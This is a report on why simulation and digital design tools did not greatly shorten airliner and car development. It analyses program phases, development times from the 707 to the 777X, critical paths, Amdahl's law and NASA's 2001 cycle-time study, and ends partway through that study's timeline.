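# Why Simulation Did Not Make Airliner and Car Development Much Faster

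## How airliners and cars are developed, and where simulation comes in

Developing an airliner or a car means turning an idea for a new model into a design that a factory can build and customers can buy. Since the 1970s, computers have taken over a large part of this work. Engineers now use them to draw parts, check their strength, study airflow and predict what happens in a crash, where their predecessors depended on drawing boards, wind tunnels and prototypes. A new airliner still takes about seven years from the decision to build it to its first flight with paying passengers, and car programs have become shorter only unevenly, although many people in both industries expected computers to make programs much shorter. To explain why, this section describes what engineers do during those years and which parts of the work a computer can do for them.

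### An airliner program

In 1998 NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, modeled how manufacturers developed a new airframe, meaning the aircraft without its engines. NASA based the model on a Boeing paper about wing design and published accounts of the Boeing 777, a large twin-engine airliner of the 1990s, so it suits clean-sheet designs, which start from scratch, better than derivatives, which modify an existing aircraft. Spitz, Golaszewski and colleagues (2001) described the model in *Development Cycle Time Simulation for Civil Aircraft* and presented it to two aircraft design groups. Both accepted its basic structure, but one had helped NASA build it, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the model.

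The model has five phases and lasts eight years. The manufacturers added tooling as a separate item.

| Phase | Length | Output | Share of development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early configuration and market analysis | 12 months or more | A specification to offer to airlines | Not counted |
| Product definition | 24 months | A fixed outer shape | 10% |
| Detailed design | 18 months | Manufacturing drawings and data | 30% |
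| Tooling, facilities and equipment | No separate length | A factory ready to build the aircraft | 20% |
| Fabrication, assembly and ground testing | 30 months | Test aircraft ready to fly | 30% |
| Flight testing | About 12 months | A certified aircraft and the first delivery | 10% |

The manufacturer analyzes the market almost continuously. It talks to airlines about the routes they want to fly and the loads they want to carry, and considers whether an existing model or a derivative would meet those needs. If neither would, the company writes a specification for a new aircraft, with performance guarantees, and starts looking for buyers. Once enough airlines have ordered, top management formally launches the program by giving authority to proceed. An airliner's development time runs from launch to entry into service, the first airline flight with paying passengers, so it leaves out most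 of this first phase.

Product definition settles the outer shape. In NASA's model, it consists of three rounds of design and wind-tunnel testing, each about eight months long. Every round uses four wind-tunnel models in parallel: one for cruising flight, one for the low speeds of takeoff and landing, one for stability and control, and one for the loads on the structure. NASA assumes that the first design misses its performance or handling targets, the second meets only the performance targets, and the third meets both.

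Detailed design takes the project from an outer shape to the point where workers can cut metal. Separate teams handle the wings, fuselage, landing gear, fuel system, wiring, cockpit and so on, and they have to make the parts fit and work together. The manufacturers told Spitz and colleagues that the cockpit, wings and horizontal tail usually take longest. Some design limits have little to do with flight, such as the sizes aluminum sheet comes in or the turning radius of the railway that carries the parts.

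Then the factory makes components, which takes about a year, and assembles the first aircraft. A typical program builds seven test airframes. Five fly and two stay on the ground. Engineers load one of the grounded airframes to check its strength, which is called static testing, and load the other repeatedly to imitate years of service, which is called fatigue testing. Meanwhile, engineers in laboratories connect the electronics, controls and software and look for faults in how they interact.

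Flight testing checks the predictions and gathers the evidence for the type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design. A new aircraft needed perhaps 1,800 to 2,000 flight hours at the time of the study. One test aircraft flies 30 to 50 hours a month, so a fleet of three or four needs about a year.

In practice the phases overlap. The first five or six aircraft are at different stages at the same time, and software development runs alongside hardware design and often takes longer. Airbus later described its own process as having 15 checkpoints, which it calls maturity gates, and the phases in that process overlap too. Airbus makes the first parts, prepares its factories and builds its test equipment during the design phase, and it tests some aircraft while still building others.

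### A car program

Car development follows a similar sequence, with more weight on appearance. *Value Proposition Development of Early Stage Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis* (Alexander, 2009) describes this sequence, based on published research and interviews with current and former staff of four car companies. Alexander worked for a firm that sold airflow software and argued for using it earlier, but his outline of the process does not depend on that argument.

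Car designers begin with 10 to 20 concepts on paper. They make small clay models of the promising ones, then full-size clay models of those they keep. A full-size model can cost $200,000 and take a month to build. Management picks one and declares a styling freeze, after which the surfaces visible to customers should no longer change. Engineers then have to fit the structure, engine and everything else under those surfaces. They build structural prototypes by hand and test them, in at least two rounds. Each prototype can cost more than $1 million.

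The freeze is so strict because of the tooling. The presses that stamp the body panels cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, take two or three years to build, and can accommodate changes of only a few millimeters. One of Alexander's interviewees said of a frozen surface that "it takes an act of God to change it." The last step is the move to the factory, with final prototypes and trial runs before production starts. Many faults show up at this point, and engineers usually fix them by adding parts, because changing the existing ones would mean changing the tools.

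In *Product Development in the World Auto Industry*, Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987) treated the same work as a flow of information. Concept generation yields a written statement of what the car should be. Product planning turns that statement into targets for performance, cost and styling. Product engineering turns the targets into drawings, and production engineering turns the drawings into tools, plant layouts and work instructions. Within each activity, engineers set a goal, propose alternatives, build and test models of them, and choose. If the test results are unsatisfactory, they repeat the cycle.

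### The tools and what they were meant to replace

Engineers use simulation at the building and testing steps of that cycle. If they can try out a design on a computer, they don't have to wait for a workshop to build it.

Computer-aided design (CAD) replaced the drawing board by letting engineers draw parts as digital models. Computer-aided engineering (CAE), also called simulation here, uses computer models to predict how a design will behave before anyone builds it. Two kinds of CAE matter most for airliners and cars.

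Finite element analysis divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates how they push and pull on one another, which gives the stress, bending, vibration or crushing of the whole. Engineers hoped it would replace strength tests on physical specimens and, in the car industry, crash tests on prototypes. The possible saving was large, since one car model in Alexander's account went through 120 physical crash tests, with vehicles that cost €450,000 each early in development and €5,000 once the factory was making them. Simulation also let engineers replay a crash slowly and look at parts that cameras could not film.

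Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates the flow of air or another fluid around or through a design, and was meant to replace wind-tunnel tests. It was less established in car development than crash simulation, at least in 2009, when Alexander found that car makers typically left airflow analysis until much of the styling was done. Engineers can often make a car's structure safer without changing its outer shape, but improving the airflow tends to require a different shape, which brings them into conflict with the stylists.

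A digital mock-up is a shared three-dimensional model of the whole product, which engineers use to check that all the parts fit together. It replaced the full-size physical mock-up, which Boeing had used before the 777 to check fit and to define some shapes that flat drawings could not show accurately.

Aircraft and car makers took decades to adopt digital design and simulation. CFD goes back to about 1960. By the 1980s car makers were keeping CAD files alongside their engineering drawings, and in the early 1990s Boeing defined the 777 entirely in digital form. Crash simulation spread through the car industry in the 1990s. Ford started a company-wide program for digital design and engineering in 1996, according to Gardnerweb's *Networking the Organization*. Progress was still uneven. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* reports that in the late 1990s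 some Japanese car makers still relied partly on two-dimensional and wire-frame models, while American and European firms made much more use of full three-dimensional ones. The tools are still changing, and in 2026 GM described a virtual wind tunnel that uses AI to show designers in real time how a change to a surface affects drag.

### What people expected

People expected simulation to cut calendar time by about half, because a simulation takes less time than building and testing a prototype, so each round of the cycle should be quicker. They also expected engineers to find faults earlier, before the company had paid for tools, and so avoid rework, the repetition of design, tooling or testing that people thought they had finished.

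One of NASA's ten goals of 1997 was to provide design tools and experimental aircraft that would "cut the development cycle time for aircraft in half", according to the National Academies' *Achieving NASA's Goals with Breakthrough Technologies*. Spitz and colleagues later judged that the agency's research programs could not reach this target. The National Academies also thought that virtual design and testing could replace the physical testing of aircraft and engines, or at least greatly reduce the time and money spent on it.

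In June 1998 The Auto Channel (1998) reported that Ford was using its new system, C3P, to cut development from 37 months to 24, counted from program approval to "Job One", the first car off the production line. Paul Blumberg, the Ford director in charge of product development systems, then wanted to reach 18 months or less, about half the original time. WardsAuto's *C3P New Acronym Signals Big Change at Ford* says the company planned to design, simulate and test a vehicle electronically long before anyone built a physical prototype. Richard Riff, who managed the project office, conceded that nobody had done this before and that others expected Ford to fail.

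The aircraft manufacturers who spoke to Spitz and colleagues were more guarded. They aimed to cut engineering hours by 13 to 20 percent, tooling hours by 5 to 12 percent and test activity by 8 to 12 percent over five years. Most of these are targets for reducing effort, so a company could meet them all and still deliver its next aircraft no sooner.

### Hours, cost and calendar time

Engineering hours are the total hours worked by everyone on the project. Development cost is what a company spends to get a product ready for sale, including the cost of those hours, prototypes, test facilities, tools and factory equipment. Calendar time is the time between two dates. A new tool can greatly reduce one of these while barely changing the others.

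A change in the total hours of work does not always change the finish date, because engineers work in parallel. Every project has a critical path, the longest chain of tasks that depend on one another, which sets the earliest possible finish date. In an example from Clark and colleagues, a task that takes a week longer than planned makes the car a week late if it is on the critical path. If the task is elsewhere and had a week to spare, the company pays for the extra work but the car still arrives on time. Likewise, saving time on a task can bring the finish date forward only if the task is on the critical path.

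The wing of the Airbus A340-600, a stretched version of an earlier model, contains many rib feet, small flanges that bolt the skin to the ribs inside. Each differs slightly from its neighbor, and one engineer using ordinary CAD would have needed about a year to design and analyze them all. According to Spitz and colleagues, Airbus wrote software that generated the models automatically, and the job then took less than one person's working day (presumably not counting the time spent writing the software). This saved nearly a year of engineering hours, but it would have shortened the program by that much only if a single engineer had been doing the job while everyone else waited.

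In NASA's model, product definition takes 24 of the 84 months that follow market analysis, more than a quarter, but accounts for only 10 percent of the cost. Wind-tunnel work probably accounts for less than 3 percent. Replacing all wind-tunnel work with simulation would therefore save little money directly, though it might save months. On the 777, however, Spitz and colleagues concluded that Boeing's digital methods of product definition had reduced costs and improved quality without much effect on the length of the design cycle.

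Clark and colleagues collected figures on 29 car development projects that reached the market between 1980 and 1987. The average project used 2.58 million engineering hours and took 54 months. The Japanese projects needed about a third of the hours and two-thirds of the time of the American and European ones. Some of the gap in hours arose because Japanese firms left more of the engineering to suppliers, whose hours are mostly missing from the raw figures. A company cannot shorten a project simply by hiring more engineers. In the 72 projects from 1980 to 1999 discussed in MIT Sloan Management Review, the firms that brought cars to market sooner also used fewer engineering hours.

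Calendar times are also hard to compare because people start counting at different stages. Clark and colleagues counted from the start of concept work until the car went on sale. Ford counted from program approval to the first production car. One of the measures in WardsAuto's *Detroit Faster on Its Feet* starts later, when the clay model is approved and the styling is complete. A GM spokesman told the magazine that "everybody measures it differently" and that a fair comparison between companies was impossible.

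## How long programs have taken since the 1960s

Airliner programs are easier to time than car programs because the manufacturer announces the launch and the first airline usually publicizes the first passenger flight. Measured between those dates, a clean-sheet airliner from Boeing or Airbus now takes nearly twice as long to develop as it did between the 1950s and the early 1990s. American car programs became shorter. GM needed 60 months or more to develop a new car around 1980 and about 24 in the early 2000s, although the two figures may not cover the same work.

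### Dates for twelve airliners

The table lists twelve airliners in order of launch. The planned date is the one the manufacturer gave at launch. Where a company named only a year, the months are counted to the middle of that year, so the planned length and the delay can each be wrong by about six months. Dates with an asterisk are commonly cited but have not been checked against an original announcement. The others come from company announcements and news reports.

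| Aircraft | Launch | Planned service | Actual service | Planned months | Months late | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707 | Oct 1955* | – | Oct 1958* | – | – | 36 |
| Boeing 747 | Apr 1966* | – | Jan 1970* | – | – | 45 |
| Airbus A320 | Mar 1984* | – | Apr 1988* | – | – | 49 |
| Boeing 777 | Oct 1990* | May 1995 (first delivery)* | Jun 1995* | 55 | None | 56 |
| Airbus A380 | Dec 2000 | Early 2006 | Oct 2007 | 62 | 20 | 82 |
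| Boeing 787 | Apr 2004 | May 2008 (first delivery) | Oct 2011 | About 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Airbus A350 | Dec 2006 | Mid-2013* | Jan 2015* | 79 | 18 | 97 |
| Airbus A220 | Jul 2008* | 2013* | Jul 2016* | 60 | 36 | 96 |
| Comac C919 | 2008* | 2016* | May 2023* | About 96 | About 82 | About 178 |
| Boeing 737 MAX (derivative) | Aug 2011* | 2017* | May 2017* | About 71 | None | 69 |
| Embraer E190-E2 (derivative) | Jun 2013* | First half of 2018* | Apr 2018* | Up to 60 | None | 58 |
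| Boeing 777X (derivative) | Nov 2013 | 2020 (first delivery) | Not yet; Boeing expects first delivery in 2027 | About 80 | 78 to 89 if delivered in 2027 | 158 to 169 if delivered in 2027 |

The length of the A380's delay depends on which plan is used as the baseline. Airbus' shareholders approved the aircraft on December 19, 2000. Airbus then planned for it to enter service in early 2006, according to the company announcement reproduced in Travel News Asia's *AIRBUS LAUNCHES 21st CENTURY A380 JETLINER* (2000). Aviation Week gives the same launch date and reports that Airbus then expected a first flight in 2004. By the time Airbus unveiled the aircraft, the first customer, Singapore Airlines, planned to begin service in the second quarter of 2006, according to FlightGlobal's *Government leaders and airline chiefs join 4,500 guests to greet unveiling*. The A380 first flew in April 2005, and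 Airbus' *A380, world's largest commercial aircraft, successfully takes to the skies* (2005) gave the second half of 2006 for its entry into service.

Singapore Airlines carried its first A380 passengers on October 25, 2007, ten days after delivery, according to Airbus' *challenges and achievements 2006 2009*. That was about 20 months later than planned at launch, and HeraldNet's *Airbus A380 'a new milestone'* called the delivery nearly two years late. The aircraft was only 10 to 15 months behind the April 2005 plan.

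Boeing launched the 787, then called the 7E7, on April 26, 2004. Boeing (2004) expected production to begin in 2006, the first flight in 2007, and certification, delivery and service in 2008. Seven months before the first delivery was due in May 2008, Boeing (2007) postponed it to late November or December. The company described this as a six-month delay and said it would not materially affect earnings.

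ANA, the Japanese airline whose order had launched the program, took delivery in September 2011 (ANA, 2011), 40 months after the original target. The first passengers flew from Tokyo to Hong Kong on October 26 (ANA, 2011), exactly seven and a half years after the program's launch.

The 777X is a derivative of the 777 with new engines and a new composite wing. Boeing launched it on November 17, 2013, aiming for a first delivery in 2020 (Boeing, 2013). In October 2025 Boeing moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge (FOX 13 Seattle, *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays*, 2025). In July 2026 it still expected to deliver the first plane in 2027 (Boeing, 2026). GE Aerospace, which makes the engines, said in September that a seal durability problem would not delay entry into service in 2027 (KSL, *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal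 issue will not delay Boeing 777X*).

Customers and the trade press have become less confident. In late October 2026, Emirates president Tim Clark hoped to receive the first 777X in May or June 2027. By November 11 he did not expect it until late 2027, according to *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787* on the German aviation site airliners.de. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay. A delivery in December 2027 would come 169 months after launch, about three times as long as Boeing needed for the original 777.

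### Planned length and delay

A program can take seven years because the manufacturer expected seven years of work, or because it scheduled four and ran into trouble it did not foresee or did not admit. These cases need different explanations. People had expected simulation to help shorten schedules and reduce delays.

The 787 and the A350 took a similar time to develop, but the 787 fell much further behind schedule. Boeing planned to develop it in about 50 months, roughly what Airbus had needed for the A320 in the 1980s, and ran more than three years late. Airbus allowed 79 months for the A350, longer than any of the four older clean-sheet airliners in the table took, and still ran a year and a half late. The A380 was in between, with a plan of 62 months, and ran 20 months late.

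The 707, 747, A320 and 777 took an average of 46.5 months from launch to service, and the A380, 787 and A350 took just under 90. The three newer aircraft were planned to take about 64 months on average and were an average of 26 months late. Roughly 17 of the 43 extra months were therefore planned, and 26 were delay. This assumes the older aircraft were all on time. If some were late, their average plan was shorter than 46.5 months, and planned lengths have grown by more than 17 months.

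NASA hoped in 1997 to cut development time in half, but none of the later plans came close to that. Half of the 777's time would have been 28 months. Boeing's plan for the 787 was the most ambitious of the three, and it was only about six months shorter than the time the 777 had taken. Manufacturers have strong reasons to promise airlines an early delivery, so if they had believed that simulation could save two years, they would probably have planned for it.

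Some programs finish on time. Fehrm, an analyst at the aviation news site Leeham News, and Tam and Telesca, two former development and certification managers, wrote in *Bjorn's Corner* (2021) that aircraft projects exceed their cost and time estimates "with very few exceptions". One exception they give is the 777, which kept to its schedule but cost Boeing twice the estimate. Embraer, a Brazilian manufacturer, planned for the E190-E2 to enter service in the first half of 2018, and the Norwegian airline Widerøe began flying it that April. The 737 MAX was also on time, but regulators grounded it in 2019 after two fatal crashes, so meeting the schedule is not evidence that its design was sound.

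The E190-E2 and the 737 MAX are both derivatives. The E190-E2 has new wings and engines but keeps much of the fuselage of an earlier jet, so Embraer had less to design and fewer unknowns. However, starting from an existing aircraft does not guarantee a short program, as the 777X shows. Versions of the same aircraft can also be ready at different times. Boeing launched the longest version of the 737 MAX, the 737-10, in 2017 and planned for it to enter service in 2020. It completed certification flight testing of the 737-10 and the shorter 737-7 by July 2026, and expected to first deliver both in 2027. In September 2026 the 737-10 was still not certified, but Boeing's chief executive expected certification "very soon", according to Vasile (2026), in *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming ‘Very Soon,’ Boeing CEO Says*.

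### What trend studies found

AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, found a similar increase across more aircraft. It measured the time from first order to entry into service for programs from the 707 and the Douglas DC-8 to the A350 and the Bombardier CSeries (now the Airbus A220). Its trend line rose from under four years in the 1950s through the 1980s to an average of more than six years in the 2000s.

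When AirInsight could not find the first day of service, it estimated the date as fifteen days after the first delivery. The real gap was ten days for the A380 and about a month for the 787, so this could hardly affect a trend measured in years. For some Airbus models, AirInsight counted from the program's announcement, because Airbus announced orders that it may not yet have finalized. That could matter more, but probably not enough to explain an increase of two years.

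Another comparison, by AirInsight, included only the first type in each family, because regulators typically certify derivatives much faster. If derivatives were included, the average could fall in a period when manufacturers mostly put new engines on old airframes, even if clean-sheet designs took as long as ever.

Before the A350 and the CSeries entered service, AirInsight wrote that new aircraft had once routinely taken 48 months and now appeared to take 60 to 72, plus delays. Both aircraft took about 96 months.

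Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner* (February 2026) compared airliners certified under Part 25, the US safety rules for large aircraft, and reported that development times from launch to entry into service "have doubled". The averages from the table, 46.5 and 90 months, give almost the same ratio. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because there are so few large airliners that any study has to count many of the same ones.

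### Where the count starts

Fehrm and colleagues wrote that Boeing estimated five years for the 787 and took nine. But the program took less than seven and a half years from launch to first delivery. Nine years before that delivery was September 2002, more than a year before Boeing's board agreed to offer the aircraft to airlines. The nine years must therefore include early design work, unless Fehrm and colleagues rounded up a lot. Their figures also imply a four-year delay, but the first delivery was three years and four months later than planned.

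Other programs have even more possible start dates. Airbus' owners agreed to the commercial launch of the A380 six months before its formal launch, where the chief executive thanked people who had worked on the project for four years. Airbus first launched the A350 in December 2004, with the same fuselage width as older Airbus models. Customers wanted something more radical, so the company redesigned the aircraft with a wider fuselage and launched it again in December 2006.

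| Aircraft | Starting point | Months to first passenger service |
|---|---|---|
| A380 | Start of the four years of work, about December 1996 | About 130 |
| A380 | Commercial launch, June 2000 | 88 |
| A380 | Formal launch, December 2000 | 82 |
| 787 | Board agrees to offer the aircraft, December 2003 | 94 |
| 787 | Formal launch, April 2004 | 90 |
| A350 | First launch, December 2004 | 121 |
| A350 | Launch of the redesigned aircraft, December 2006 | 97 |

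The end point matters much less, because first delivery and first passenger flight are usually only weeks apart. AirInsight said a program should take 10 to 12 years from the first concept, and the A380's 130 months fall within that range.

Development time is better measured from launch than from the first sketch, because a launch has a date and is when the company commits most of the money. But this measure can hide a change in the total time, since a manufacturer will appear faster if it does more of the design before launch and slower if it launches early to win orders. To know whether the whole effort has become longer, one would need to know when serious work began on the older aircraft as well as the newer ones, and companies rarely announce that.

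### How much a few programs can show

Large clean-sheet airliners are rare. CBS News' *Boeing To Delay 787 Deliveries By 6 Months* noted that the 787 was Boeing's first all-new jet since airlines began flying the 777 in 1995, and no clean-sheet design that Boeing or Airbus began has entered service since the A350. The two companies therefore provide only three cases from this century, the A380, the 787 and the A350. Statistical tests are of little use with so few, particularly when the A380 is the largest airliner ever built and the 787 was the first with a fuselage made mainly of carbon fiber.

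Still, the increase remains if any one of the three is left out. The average is 89.5 months without the 787 and 86 months without the A350. Even the A380, the quickest of the three, took 26 months longer than the 777, the slowest of the four older aircraft.

The choice of older aircraft affects the comparison somewhat. By the commonly cited dates, Airbus launched the A340 in June 1987 and it entered service in March 1993, 69 months later. That is well above the average for its time, so the increase may have been more gradual than it appears in the table.

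Larger aircraft don't fully explain the longer programs either. The A220 is slightly smaller than the A320 but took 96 months to develop, compared with 49 for the A320. Bombardier, the Canadian company that developed the A220, had never built an airliner of that size, and its inexperience probably accounts for some of the difference. Inexperience must also account for part of the 15 years the C919 took, since it was the first large airliner from Comac, a Chinese state-owned company founded in 2008. The averages above exclude both programs because they are weak evidence of what simulation did for experienced manufacturers.

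A table of aircraft in service also omits canceled and unfinished programs, which makes recent development look faster than it was. Mitsubishi launched a regional jet in 2008, planned to begin deliveries in 2013, and canceled the program in 2023 without delivering any. The table also can't include a final figure for the 777X, Boeing's slowest current program, until the aircraft enters service.

Simulation may have saved time even though programs now take longer. Newer airliners are more complicated and have to meet more safety rules, so without computers they might have taken even longer to develop. But airlines are not receiving new aircraft sooner, and any time engineers saved has been offset by time added elsewhere.

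### Cars

The longest series of development times for cars comes from an early-2000s WardsAuto article about how Detroit had sped up. Most of its figures are for GM.

| Period or model | Months | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GM cars of the 1950s, such as the Chevrolet Bel Air | 22 | Not stated |
| 1970s and early 1980s | 60 or more | From agreement on the final design to the market |
| 1988 Chevrolet Corsica | 45 | Not stated |
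| Mid-1990s, industry talk | 36 | Not stated |
| Early 2000s, most GM programs | 24 | Not stated |
| Early 2000s, some GM programs still under way | 18 | Not stated |

These are figures that companies and journalists quoted, not averages from a sample of projects. The magazine also lists the Hummer H2, at 16 months, and the Ford GT, at 14, but these were specialty vehicles, so their times are weak evidence of how long an ordinary family car took to develop.

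The 60-month figure is hard to reconcile with the 54-month average that Clark and colleagues found for the 1980s, because they started counting earlier, at the beginning of concept work. If between a third and a half of their projects were Japanese, the average would be a little over 40 months in Japan and a little over 60 elsewhere. If WardsAuto is right that its interval began when the design was final, an American car needed more than 60 months from that point, plus the time for all the earlier work. It seems more likely that the 60 months already included much of that work.

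If so, some of the improvement since 1980 comes from measuring from a later starting point. By the early 2000s car makers were talking about going from design freeze to production in as little as 12 months, and a company that quotes such an interval can appear to have saved years without working any faster. Development almost certainly did get faster too, though by how much is uncertain. GM's 24 months compares with the 36 that were usual less than ten years earlier, and during those years Detroit's car makers were also responding more quickly to each other's models.

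GM's 24-month development time was about the same as in the 1950s, when the industry had few computers. WardsAuto attributed the later slowdown to government safety and emissions standards and to growing bureaucracy inside the companies. The cars of the early 2000s had to meet those standards and contained far more equipment, so returning to the old speed was still an achievement. Airliner manufacturers also slowed down, and they have not returned to their earlier speed.

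The comparison by Clark and colleagues includes Japan and Europe, but it covers only one period, so it gives no trend for either. Experts told WardsAuto that Toyota and Honda were probably still the fastest in the early 2000s, and Toyota was reportedly aiming for 12 months. This suggests the Japanese companies had kept at least some of their lead, although the 12-month figure is a reported target rather than a measured time. The evidence that car development became much faster between the 1980s and the 2000s therefore comes mainly from American companies, which had started out slow.

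Simulation does not account for the whole improvement, either. WardsAuto dates the car makers' enthusiasm for virtual-reality tools to the mid-1990s, when people were already talking about 36-month programs. Before that, Detroit had adopted simultaneous engineering, in which designers, engineers and factory staff work on a vehicle together from the start. Computers probably contributed to the later reductions. Rick Spina, who managed program planning at GM, told the magazine that mathematical models had "dramatically reduced" the number of times engineers had to build a prototype, drive it and adjust it.

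The claim that development became no faster in the age of simulation therefore fits airliners far better than cars. Large airliners now take nearly twice as long to go from launch to service. American car development is faster than it was around 1980, and some car makers have become faster still in the 2020s.

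## Why faster analysis did not shorten the whole schedule

Faster analysis shortens a program only if other work is waiting for the results. Much of an airliner program is spent building tools, test rigs and aircraft, and quicker calculations do not speed up that work. The possible saving therefore depends on where analysis comes in the schedule. A 2001 study for NASA tried to calculate the saving, and its figures show that such estimates can easily be too high.

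### The critical path

A project's critical path sets its earliest finish date. Tasks off that path can slip for some time before they delay something else. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, calls this time float, or slack.

Suppose a company is developing a new wing flap, and the work consists of five tasks.

| Task | Months | Can start after |
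|---|---|---|
| Choose the shape | 6 | – |
| Analyze the stresses | 4 | The shape |
| Build and test a specimen | 5 | The stress analysis |
| Build the mold | 12 | The shape |
| Make the first flap | 3 | The specimen test and the mold |

The chain through the mold takes 6 + 12 + 3 = 21 months. This is the critical path, so it determines when the flap is ready. The chain through the stress analysis takes 6 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 18 months, so the analysis and the specimen test share three months of float.

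If simulation cuts the stress analysis from four months to one, the company saves three months of engineers' work and the specimen test ends three months earlier. But the company still has to wait for the mold, so the flap still takes 21 months. If simulation instead cuts the choice of shape from six months to two, both chains become four months shorter and the flap takes 17 months.

Building the mold faster would also shorten the schedule. If the company builds it in six months instead of 12, the chain through the mold falls to 15 months. The chain through the stress analysis still takes 18, so the company saves three months, not six. To save more, it would now have to speed up the analysis or the specimen test, which would not have shortened the schedule before.

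Real programs are harder to analyze than this because their phases overlap, so adding up the phase lengths overstates the total. To predict how much time a new tool will save, a planner has to know which tasks depend on which others. On February 6, 2026, Leeham News's series on faster aircraft development discussed how AI speeds up processes, and three weeks later it discussed AI and the program plan. These are separate subjects because a tool used off the critical path saves hours of work without shortening the schedule.

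### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computer's work helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. The same formula works for a schedule:

Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of critical-path time that the new tool affects, and s is how many times faster the tool makes that work. If the original schedule has length 1, the unaffected work still takes 1 − p and the affected work now takes p/s. The speedup is the old length divided by the new length.

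In the flap example, choosing the shape takes six of the 21 months, so p is about 0.29. Simulation makes this three times as fast, so s is 3. The formula gives a speedup of 1.24, which is 21 months divided by 17. If choosing the shape took no time, s would be infinite, p/s would be zero and the speedup would reach its maximum of 1/(1 − p), or 1.4, but the project would still take 15 months. For the stress analysis, p is zero, so the speedup is 1 however fast the computer is.

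This is what the formula gives for a program that originally takes 72 months:

| Share of critical path affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 months | 66 months | 65 months |
| 25% | 63 months | 56 months | 54 months |
| 50% | 54 months | 40 months | 36 months |
| 75% | 45 months | 23 months | 18 months |

Even an infinitely fast tool can halve the program only if it affects at least half of the critical path. If it affects a quarter, going from ten times as fast to infinitely fast saves less than two months. The early improvements had already removed most of the waiting for calculations, so computers could become thousands of times faster without making airliners ready much sooner.

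The formula tends to overestimate how much time a schedule will save. It assumes that the critical path stays the same, but in the flap example the path changed as soon as the mold became quick to build. It also assumes that engineers do the same amount of analysis as before. If they use a faster tool to examine more designs, the affected work takes longer than p/s.

### NASA's goal of halving development time

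Spitz and colleagues wanted to find out whether NASA's research could halve airframe development time by 2022. They added a monthly timeline to the agency's Tailored Cost Model, a spreadsheet that estimated the cost of a new airliner mainly from its weight. They based the timeline on their interviews with the two design groups and further discussions with people in the industry. The baseline was 72 months, not counting early market analysis. That is a year less than in NASA's phase model, in which the phases follow one another.

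NASA supplied a list of 20 research programs. Spitz and colleagues dropped the engine programs and two others that would hardly affect development, which left 11 technologies. Most were methods of calculation or prediction, including ways to predict airflow at takeoff and landing, airframe noise, ice formation, and how the structure bends and vibrates under air loads. Seven of the 11 affected wind-tunnel testing, and most of those seven also affected flight testing, but none of the 11 affected tooling.

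NASA gave a low and a high estimate of what each technology would save. The "most likely" figure fell between them, closer to the high estimate for more mature technologies. For example, if a technology was at step 4 of NASA's nine-step readiness scale and might cut a task by 10 to 20 percent, the most likely cut was 18 percent. Spitz and colleagues then combined the savings by multiplying the fractions of work that would remain after each cut. Three technologies that cut flight testing by 10, 20 and 20 percent would together leave 57.6 percent of it.

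They also assumed that a percentage cut in the cost of a task would shorten it by the same percentage. This is a strong assumption, because a company can do a job with fewer people and take just as long.

Spitz and colleagues could not determine whether the technologies would reduce only test engineering or test development as well. Test engineers decide what to test, design the rigs and instruments, supervise the tests and analyze the data. The development workshop builds the rigs, fits the instruments and carries out the tests. They therefore calculated the results under both assumptions for programs starting in 2007 and in 2022.

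| Starting year and estimate | Cut in wind-tunnel work | Cut in flight testing | Total if only test engineering shrinks | Total if test development shrinks too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, low | 19% | 19% | 70 months | 63 months |
| 2007, most likely | 26.4% | 26.4% | 70 months | 59 months |
| 2007, high | 32.5% | 32.5% | 68 months | 55 months |
| 2022, low | 70.6% | 46.9% | 65 months | 42 months |
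| 2022, most likely | 85.5% | 61.2% | 64 months | 36 months |
| 2022, high | 93.2% | 71.1% | 63 months | 30 months |

These totals are for a 300-seat aircraft, but they are the same for 225, 150 and 100 seats. In the most likely case for 2022, the program falls from 72 months to 64 (11 percent) if only test engineering shrinks, and to 36 (50 percent) if test development shrinks too. Most of the difference depends on whether simulation lets a manufacturer do without physical tests or only prepare and interpret them faster.

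The study concluded that NASA's goal of halving development time was "not achievable", even though its 36-month result is exactly half of 72 months. It did not reconcile the two. Spitz and colleagues suggested that NASA's experts might have understated how quickly the technologies would progress. That could explain a result that fell short of the goal, but not why 36 months would be too long. They also thought that halving development time might require a radical redesign of the process, whereas their study looked only at improving the existing one.

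Spitz and colleagues were concerned that the programs overlapped, which is a better reason to distrust the 36 months. Seven technologies were supposed to reduce the same wind-tunnel work, and the calculation treated their savings as independent. But a manufacturer can cancel a test only once, even if two methods each make it unnecessary. Spitz's team did not analyze these overlaps in detail, and recommended that NASA replace programs that duplicated one another's savings.

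The size of the reduction also depends on what counts as development. If a year of market analysis is included, the program would fall from 84 months to 48, a cut of 43 percent. This may partly explain the verdict, although the study does not mention it.

### The timeline behind the 36 months

The schedule contains a bigger problem than any of these. Spitz and colleagues gave the length of each block of work and a rule for when it starts, enough to rebuild most of the timeline. The table's last column applies the most likely cuts for 2022, including those to test development.

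| Work | Starts | Length | Ends | Ends after the 2022 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product definition | Month 0 | 24 months | Month 24 | About month 24 |
| Wind-tunnel work | Month 12 | 24 months | Month 36 | About month 15 |
| Tooling and facilities | Month 18 | 36 months | Month 54 | Month 54 |
| Detailed design | Month 24 | 18 months | Month 42 | About month 42 |
| Tests on the flight-control rig | After wind-tunnel engineering | 30 months | Month 66 at the latest | Month 42 at the earliest |
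| Flight testing | 9 months after wind-tunnel work | 28 months | Month 73 | About month 35 |

Flight testing takes 28 months here because it includes planning the tests and preparing the aircraft and instruments. The flying itself takes about a year.

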